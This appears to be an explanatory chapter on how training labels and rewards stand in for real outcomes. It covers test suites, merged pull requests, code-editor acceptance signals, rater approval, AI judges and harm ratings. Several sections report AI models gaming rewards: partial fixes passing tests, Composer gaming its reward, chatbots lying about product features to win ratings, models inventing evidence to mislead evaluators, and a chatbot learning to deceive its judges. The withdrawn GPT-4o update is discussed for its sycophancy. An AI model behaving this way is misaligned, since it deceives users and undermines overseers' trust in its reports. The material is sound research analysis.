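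False acceptances can reward partial fixes. If the tests for the library that crashes on an empty file use only that one file, a change that handles only that file earns the same reward as a proper repair. If the partial fix is easier to produce, it will make up more of the rewarded attempts and training will favour it. Training only on tests also doesn't reward a model for writing code that maintainers would want to look after.

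Random errors do less damage. *Rate or Fate?* describes a noisy test by the chance that a correct attempt passes (TPR) and the chance that a wrong one does (FPR):

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

On average, a correct attempt receives $J$ more reward than a wrong one, so the reward favors correct attempts whenever $J$ is positive. If both kinds of error have probability $e$, then $J=1-2e$, the same factor by which random errors shrank the gap between two kinds of issue in the second section. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests this case by flipping test results at random during training, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

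The evidence from random flips is only partly reassuring, because real test suites make a different kind of error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test accepts the same wrong solution every time, so further attempts at the task reinforce the mistake instead of averaging it out. The paper cites an audit of two public benchmarks used for training, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

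### What happens after the merge

A merge records a maintainer's opinion at the time, and that opinion is not very stable. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. Sometimes nobody examined the change at all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research that found no recorded human review for 61.4% of pull requests by AI agents.

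Rejections are also hard to interpret. In another cited study, only 35.7% of rejected AI pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Some duplicate a fix someone else has already made, and maintainers' willingness to merge also changes over time, as it did for newcomers. Nobody can check how many rejected changes would have worked, because they were never used.

Several studies from 2026 looked at what happened to changes after they were merged, but they counted different events. Kraishan looked for reverts, which are commits that undo earlier ones. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired the change. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed individual lines of code until someone changed or deleted them.

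| Study | Event | Follow-up | Result for AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Revert | 90 days | 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, against 11.5% for humans; three other agents close to humans |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix | 30 days | 1.62 times the odds for human changes in the same projects |
| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | Up to 13 months | No clear difference from human code |
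| Xia and Miller | Corrective change to a line | Up to 13 months | 1.49 times the human rate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line | At least 5 months | Lasts longer than human code if developers supervise the agent; no reliable difference for Devin, which works more independently |

Matching a later event to the right change is as difficult here as it was for bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first collected every later fix that touched one of the same files. By this measure, 22.9% of the AI-written changes needed a fix. Human annotators and a language-model judge then checked whether each fix repaired that particular change, and the figure fell to 4.5%. If a team had used the first measure as a label, about four in five of the changes it marked as faulty would have been marked wrongly.

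Kraishan's revert rates had no such check. The search looked for revert-style messages on any commit to the file that each change altered most, so it may have counted reverts of other people's work. The low rate for Codex may also reflect the projects where people used it. The human changes came from 810 repositories, while at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from other repositories.

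The evidence that AI-written code needs more repairs is stronger, because two teams found this with different methods and compared code within the same projects. In Xia and Miller's data, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines after 180 days, a small absolute difference. Their result depends on how they sorted commits into bug fixes and other work, which they did mostly by applying rules to the commit message and file type. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the design on their own data, the result changed depending on the classifier they used. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues read the candidate fixes themselves or had a language model do so, but their estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

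Estimates of how long code survives depend even more on method. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis on 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests. The results depended, for example, on whether they included files that developers had copied from elsewhere or generated with a tool. These files contained 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the AI-written ones, and regenerating such a file replaces all its lines at once. Including them raised the share of human lines that someone had modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, which made AI-written code look much more durable by comparison.

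In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's lines of code changed sooner than human ones when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. Only three did when the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

Code survival would be a doubtful label even if it could be measured perfectly. A line may remain because it works or because nobody runs it. A developer may also rewrite good code to add a feature, so the reason for a change matters more than the change itself.

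Merges also seem to be less useful as labels when the code wasn't reviewed. Xia and Miller found that AI-written lines changed more quickly, relative to human-written ones, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a rate of change about 6% higher. The association was barely statistically significant, and projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways.

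### Training on what users keep

Companies that sell coding assistants don't have to wait for a merge, because their software records what users do with each suggestion. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses these records to train its Tab model, which predicts the user's next edit. The user accepts a prediction by pressing the Tab key.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

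$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor reported on its blog in September 2025 that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If user activity stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$). The model improved by showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which is useful, but these figures don't measure whether the accepted code was better.

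Acceptance is closer to a quick rating than to an outcome, since users usually accept a suggestion before running the code. The label also depends on how acceptance is recorded. In a similar system described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, so a good suggestion gets a negative label if the user spends longer than that reading it.

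GitHub's post *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code, and reports that a new model increased this number by 20%. It used this measure to decide which models to release, whereas the training rewards described in the post are for quality, relevance and helpfulness.

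Merged code was poor training data for GitHub's model that suggests a developer's next edit. GitHub first trained the model on internal pull requests, but the trained model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model with no special training. A pull request shows the finished change but not the intermediate edits the model had to help with.

Cursor has gone further with Composer, a model that carries out larger tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. It has twice caught the model gaming the reward. In Cursor's own comparison, Composer's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Feedback usually arrives within an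 hour of Composer suggesting an edit, so the reward cannot reflect a bug that appears the following week.

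## Raters' approval and what follows from the advice

A programmer who accepts a suggestion from a coding assistant is guessing that the code will work, and people who rate a chatbot's advice make the same kind of guess. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot which television to buy and click "thumbs up" before ordering it. If the developers care whether the customer ends up with a suitable television, this rating is a proxy label, and the customer can only give it by predicting how the purchase will turn out. Most of what the customer knows about the television comes from the chatbot, so the chatbot can get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the customer too optimistic about bad advice.

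### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the customer's prediction the *foresight value* of the advice and compare it with a *hindsight value*. Write $s$ for the facts that matter, such as which features each television really has, and $z$ for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is how well things go on average for a customer with state of mind $z$ when the facts are $s$. The foresight value averages $U$ over the customer's beliefs about the facts, written $b$:

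$$V_{\text{foresight}}=E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

The hindsight value averages $U$ over a source $P$ that does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, such as a record of the product's features or a simulation:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=E_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

The customer's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the customer buys. It also affects the foresight value by determining what the customer expects from the purchase.

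Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen and the shop has none. A suitable television at the lowest price is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot truthfully says that no television has an 8K screen, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest television has one, and the customer is 90% sure it is right, the foresight value of buying that television is $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$, but the hindsight value is −1. A rater who scores the advice immediately, before the customer discovers the truth, will prefer the false answer.

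In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot change the simulator's errors by describing a product differently. That removes the reward for misleading the customer, but the simulator's errors can still affect training. If the simulator overrates one brand, for example, training will still favour recommending that brand.

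They also prove that hindsight over a limited period approaches the full result as the period gets longer. If the reward at each step lies in a range of width $R$, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then everything that happens after $N$ steps can change the comparison between two answers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, this is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The guarantee is less reassuring for advice that does harm years later, because the formula gives late harm little weight.

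### Simulated customers for shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation covered three options, each with a price and eight features, and the customer could have a particular requirement. The chatbot could see the full list of features, but the customer could not. Afterwards, the customer chose one option or none and rated the service.

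The researchers scored the result on the utility scale from the 8K example. The score for a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.625.

The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customers, compared pairs of conversations to produce the training labels, and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected 10,000 labelled comparisons for training in each of the three settings. They trained one version of the chatbot on labels given straight after the conversation, and another on labels given after the simulated customer had learned something about the outcome.

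They used two training methods: RLHF with a reward model, using the PPO algorithm, and DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of compared answers without a reward model. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Method | When the rater gave the labels | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
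| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose almost to the maximum, but average utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K screens, while the version trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did.

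The gap between satisfaction and utility was larger with PPO, in which the chatbot tries new answers and training reinforces those that score well. This fits the earlier point that stronger selection on a proxy makes the overstatement worse.

Hindsight training made utility positive, at 0.18. This is a modest result, since a chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would score 0. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model was used to simulate outcomes, PPO still gave a utility of 0.12. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for the restaurant and course chatbots.

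Some of the effect carried over to tasks outside shopping. On the hallucination tests of TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not how strong it is in commercial chatbots. The models were small even by 2025 standards, and no human provided any of the training labels. The simulated customers had no other source of information against which to check a claim before rating it. The researchers could look up the outcome in a table, whereas the consequences of advice about a career or an illness are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough in such cases.

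### Human customers

The researchers then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant had a list of products with hidden features and a requirement such as an 8K screen. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy, and the researchers had generated its replies in advance. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

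| Chatbot's training labels | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A company that compared these chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found no real difference, although one left its customers much worse off.

The study tested many people but used only ten shopping scenarios, so it covered few conversations. The hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so it is less likely that one odd case produced the result. Participants didn't spend their own money or have to live with the product.

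In a small later study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people using chatbots in their own lives. They built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a conversation when it ends and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 recorded conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them.

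Trust and relevance changed the most, and most of the changes in trust were downward. Participants said they had revised their ratings after checking other sources or going back over their options. The change in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and participants rated six qualities, so the change could easily be due to chance. The extension also doesn't show whether the advice caused the later event. The study makes it more plausible that people revise their opinions of real advice, but the researchers did not train a model on the delayed ratings to test whether that would improve a chatbot.

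### Wrong answers that became harder to spot

Immediate ratings can also mislead when raters don't have to predict anything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had raters judge answers whose correctness didn't depend on later events, but gave them little time to check.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. In both tasks, the researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

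Evaluators judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests of their own. The reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

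| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. The arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

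Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This comparison is strong evidence that the label caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit. In the reading task, the "correct" answer was also chosen by three to five people with no time limit, so the study partly compares quick ratings with careful ones. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, compared ratings with a fact about the product.

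### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that the clicks had probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

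OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. The user trial measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that came partly from rewarding thumbs-up clicks. In the same way, a test set with the same errors as the training labels hides a judge's faults.

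The episode shows that the problem can reach a product that 500 million people use each week, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report what happened when it removed the click reward alone. It also did not measure what happened to users who followed the advice, and ratings of harm raise other difficulties.

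OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction would still be a rating, but users would have had time to see some of the results of the advice.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Experts also have to predict when they rate a research proposal. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such predictions by having the proposed research carried out. They took ideas about language models that experts had rated in an earlier study. Some came from human researchers and others from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from a topic the researcher had chosen, without saying whether a person or the system had written it. The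 researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
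| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas before the experiments and lower afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The reversal may be due to chance, because the differences after the experiments are not significant when each idea counts once. It's safer to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their lead.

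Si and colleagues did not pick ideas for their high scores, so selection does not explain the drop as it would for the top items of a ranking. Stricter reviewers in the second round would have lowered the scores of both groups. The people who worked on AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 compared with 113), which may have contributed to the drop, but reviewers rated the two groups' code and faithfulness to the original idea about equally.

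The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards they could see that some methods hardly beat a simple alternative, cost a lot to run or lacked proper comparisons. Six AI ideas had also included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. For one of these ideas, the planned study with native speakers had been a major reason for the high excitement score. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the result.

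The later scores are still ratings, and they cover only research that one person can finish in three months. But the reviewers saw real results, so their scores are closer to the target than any simulated outcome. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict whether an idea will work without running it. A model trained on the earlier ratings would learn to prefer the AI ideas.

### What AI judges learn from preferences

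Reward models and language-model judges often learn from the same quick comparisons, and developers usually check them against more comparisons of that kind. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test judges on correctness instead. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, and made 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge gets little help from differences in style.

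Each language-model judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and scored a point only if its two verdicts together favoured the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one. A judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the correct answer twice in only 25% of pairs, so the paper is too harsh when it calls GPT-4o's results little better than random guessing. That description fits reward models better, because they score each answer separately and would get 50% by chance. The five reward models tested scored between 59% and 64%, although the strongest had scored up to 97% on the reasoning tasks of an older benchmark. Tan and colleagues think that some of those tasks had probably appeared in the training data.

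Many of GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge on JudgeBench probably come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from bad labels, because it could solve only 55% of the underlying problems itself, close to its score as a judge. The highest score, 81%, came from o3-mini, a model from early 2025 that works through a problem before answering, and later models may well do better. Training on judging data also helped in some cases. A judge that the company Skywork built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53%, up from 41% for the original model.

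*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares labels more directly by training models on different labels for the same tasks: checking solutions to maths problems, judging whether answers were truthful and comparing chatbot answers. Crowdworkers' labels gave worse results than "golden" reference labels. Labels the model generated itself, chosen to be consistent with one another, did as well as the golden ones. The model was apparently capable of more than the crowd's labels had taught it. But when the researchers trained a whole assistant, the model's own labels only matched production-grade human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Carefully collected human labels may therefore avoid much of the problem.

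### Training against a judge until it fails

Researchers had seen models exploit flawed rewards long before ChatGPT, and Wen and colleagues list several cases. In 2016, Clark described a boat in a video game that kept circling to hit the same targets because they earned points. In 2017, Paulus and others found that a model trained to score well on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, wrote barely readable summaries. In 2023, Singhal and others trained a model on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and its answers became longer and worse. Developers could notice these failures by reading a few outputs, but that is harder when the outputs mislead the reader.

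Gao and others (2023) studied the problem without the cost of human raters. They used a "gold" model instead of a person to label training data for a second judge. They then trained a chatbot to score highly with the second judge and tracked its scores from both models. At first both scores rose. Later the second judge's score kept rising while the gold score fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

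Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores and measured agreement on new answers with Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used each judge to train chatbots.

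| Judge used to train the chatbot | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in the chatbot's training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores at once | 87.8 | Falls |
| The same, with the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasons first, learned from gold scores alone | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
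| 8 billion, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict which judges would fail when used to train a chatbot. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while a much smaller one with lower agreement seemed to succeed. A chatbot in training produces new answers that a fixed test does not cover. Among the judges that scored answers immediately, larger ones took longer to fail but still did.

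The two apparent successes were also misleading. When the researchers read the outputs of a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of helping the user. The Llama model still beat a Gemini model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Two other chatbots trained the same way did much worse on that benchmark, so this outcome depends on the starting model.

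The gold judge was only a proxy for a good answer, and a more accurate copy of it made the gold judge's weaknesses easier for the chatbot to exploit. Every label came from a language model, so the experiment did not measure how quickly human raters would fail under the same pressure. Still, the results show why a team should have people read the outputs even when several judges agree.

### When ratings do track quality

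Most developers rely on ratings because ratings often work. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an email can see at once whether the new one is shorter and still makes its point. The rater has almost nothing to predict, so the rating comes close to measuring the target directly. Tan and colleagues accept that people can fairly easily judge style and whether an answer follows instructions, but expect ratings to become unreliable as questions get harder.

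Ratings should also be more accurate when the rater can check the claims. Before reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 30% of the wrong programs, which they could run, but 41% to 47% of the wrong answers about a passage. This is only weak evidence, because the tasks and the evaluators differed. After reinforcement learning, the evaluators accepted 48% of the wrong programs. The model had learned to pass simple tests, so being able to run a few was not enough.

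Expert raters know what to check, but they cannot judge an idea by results that do not exist yet. In the study by Si and colleagues, the average scores of human ideas for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed after the experiments. But for individual ideas, the scores before and after were mostly only weakly correlated. The experts were about right for human ideas as a group but poor at telling which ones would succeed, and a funder or a trained judge would have to pick individual ideas.

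Complaints may be more reliable than praise, because a user who approves of a response may not have noticed its faults yet. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

How well ratings track quality also depends on the chatbot. In the shopping study with human customers, immediate ratings were correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight but not for the one trained on immediate ratings, even though the participants came from the same pool and answered the same question. Part of the correlation may come from luck, since a customer whose shop stocks the right television will be both happier and better off. Even so, a team that has checked its ratings against outcomes for one model has to check again with the next model's answers after training it on those ratings.

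## Ratings of harmfulness and harm that occurs

People who rate a text's harmfulness usually have to predict its effects, as people who rate advice do, and "harmful" has several meanings. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a toddler. The answer misplaces a decimal point, which makes the dose ten times too high, and ends by telling the parent to check the packaging. A company that wants to train a judge to catch harmful answers could label this answer in four ways.

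| What "harmful" means | Question | Label for the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| The text has a certain property | Does the answer give more than the recommended maximum dose? | Yes, as anyone with a dosing table can check |
| The text breaks a rule | Does the answer violate the company's policy? | No, if the policy allows any dose that comes with advice to check the packaging |
| The text would probably lead to injury | How often would a child come to harm if many parents got this answer? | Perhaps 4 times in 1,000 |
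| The text did lead to injury | Did this child come to harm? | No, because this parent read the packaging |

The figure in the third row is based on the assumptions that one parent in 50 would give the dose without checking and that one in five of those children would need treatment ($0.02\times0.2=0.004$).

The labels can also disagree in the other direction. A correct dose can injure a child with an unknown allergy, and a policy against all dosing advice would prohibit the correct dose too. Only the fourth label is an outcome label. Whether the others are proxies depends on the target. A team that enforces the policy wants the second label, while a team that wants to prevent injuries needs something closer to the third. A dataset that records only "harmful: yes" doesn't show which question the rater was answering.

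### Asking about features and asking about rules

Developers sometimes ask raters whether a text has certain features, then use the answers to decide whether it breaks a rule. For example, if raters say a comment contains a threat, the developers label it as breaking the rule against threats. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same labels as asking people directly if the rule has been broken.

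The researchers wrote rules for four settings: clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each setting, the researchers took 2,000 images or comments and had 20 online workers label each item by each method. Under the descriptive method, workers saw the three features but not the rule, and marked which features were present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker marked any of them. Under the normative method, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their answer.

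The descriptive method produced more violations in every setting, although the two methods should have agreed because each rule was just a list of features. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, workers who had read the rule were less likely to say that the feature was present. The methods differed most on contentious items, 63% of which received significantly different labels in the meal setting.

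The researchers checked some other explanations. The difference remained when they told the descriptive group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes would suit an office, and it remained whether workers judged the rule before or after the features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when accusing someone of breaking a rule, because a wrong accusation is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong description. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

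They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of new items. The judges trained on descriptive labels were less accurate, and they wrongly reported more violations in all four settings. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it would from adding random errors to 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1%. The comment results varied a lot between training runs, so these two figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

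The test treats people's direct judgements as correct. This is reasonable for a team that wants to automate how people apply a rule, but the test doesn't show which judge would prevent more injuries. Rules about skirts and dogs are also low-stakes, and raters may be less lenient about a drug dose. The result still gives a company reason to expect that a judge trained on questions like "does this answer contain risky medical information?" will block more answers than its own policy staff would. Balagopalan and colleagues found that few developers disclosed how they worded such questions, and recommend publishing the wording with the dataset.

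### Toxicity ratings with only two options

A rater can also find a text harmful on one reading and harmless on another. In the test described in the first section, forced yes-or-no ratings of toxicity led to the choice of a worse judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to eight commercial language models and eleven rating tasks, and explained how forced ratings lead to the wrong choice.

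Suppose 100 raters must label a comment either "toxic" or "not toxic", and 40 choose "toxic" and 60 choose "not toxic". All 60 may have thought that "not toxic" was the only reasonable answer, or 30 of them may have found both answers reasonable. In the first case, 40% of the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, and in the second case 70% do. A moderator who removes any comment for which at least half of the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer would remove this one only in the second case, but the forced-choice labels are the same in both cases.

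The paper describes the missing information with a number, $\beta$:

$$\beta=P(\text{the rater also finds "toxic" reasonable}\mid\text{the rater chose "not toxic"})$$

In the example, $\beta$ is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels are not enough to determine which answers raters found reasonable unless the raters have instructions for what to do when more than one answer fits.

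Language models resolve this kind of doubt in different ways. When they rated the fluency of summaries, for example, their values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. A model can therefore match people's forced choices and still disagree with them about which items are borderline. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models in agreement with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison allowed for more than one reasonable answer, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with human decisions.

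That second ranking depends on assumed values of $\beta$ for the human raters, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers took these values from the range they had measured in the models. If the human $\beta$ is low, the problem is smaller. The best of the usual measures, which compares the full distribution of answers instead of the majority answer, did nearly as well as the new method until the human $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

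A team can fix this with little work by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. If the team already has forced-choice labels, it can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat borderline cases. A company that blocks dangerous medical answers may want to count every "maybe" as harmful, while a researcher estimating how common such answers are may not.

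### Foster care placements and hospital injuries

Both studies compare ratings with other ratings. In a few fields, researchers have been able to compare a proxy for harm with records of injuries.

One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a risk score to reports of possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Much maltreatment is never discovered, so the developers trained the tool to predict whether the child would later enter foster care. The authorities decide whether to place a child, so the tool can also learn any mistakes that caseworkers make consistently.

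In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) compared the model's risk scores with hospital visits for injuries, which caseworkers do not decide. They linked child protection records from 2010 to 2016 with records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Children with scores in the top 5% were more likely to have a hospital visit for an injury than children in the bottom half. For injuries associated with abuse, the rates were 2.0 per 1,000 in the top 5% and 0.2 per 1,000 in the bottom half, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*.

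High-scoring children might go to hospital more often, or their records might be easier to link. The researchers therefore also looked at cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, and found no relation to the scores. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* describes a similar project in San Diego, which found no relation between a child's risk score and medical visits unconnected with maltreatment.

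This is good evidence that a model trained to predict placement also detects danger to children. It is weaker evidence that the tool ranks children well near the point where staff have to decide, because comparing the top 5% with the bottom half leaves out everyone in between. Even in the highest-risk group, only about 2 in 1,000 children had a recorded injury associated with abuse, so using hospital records instead of placement as the training label would have required far more data.

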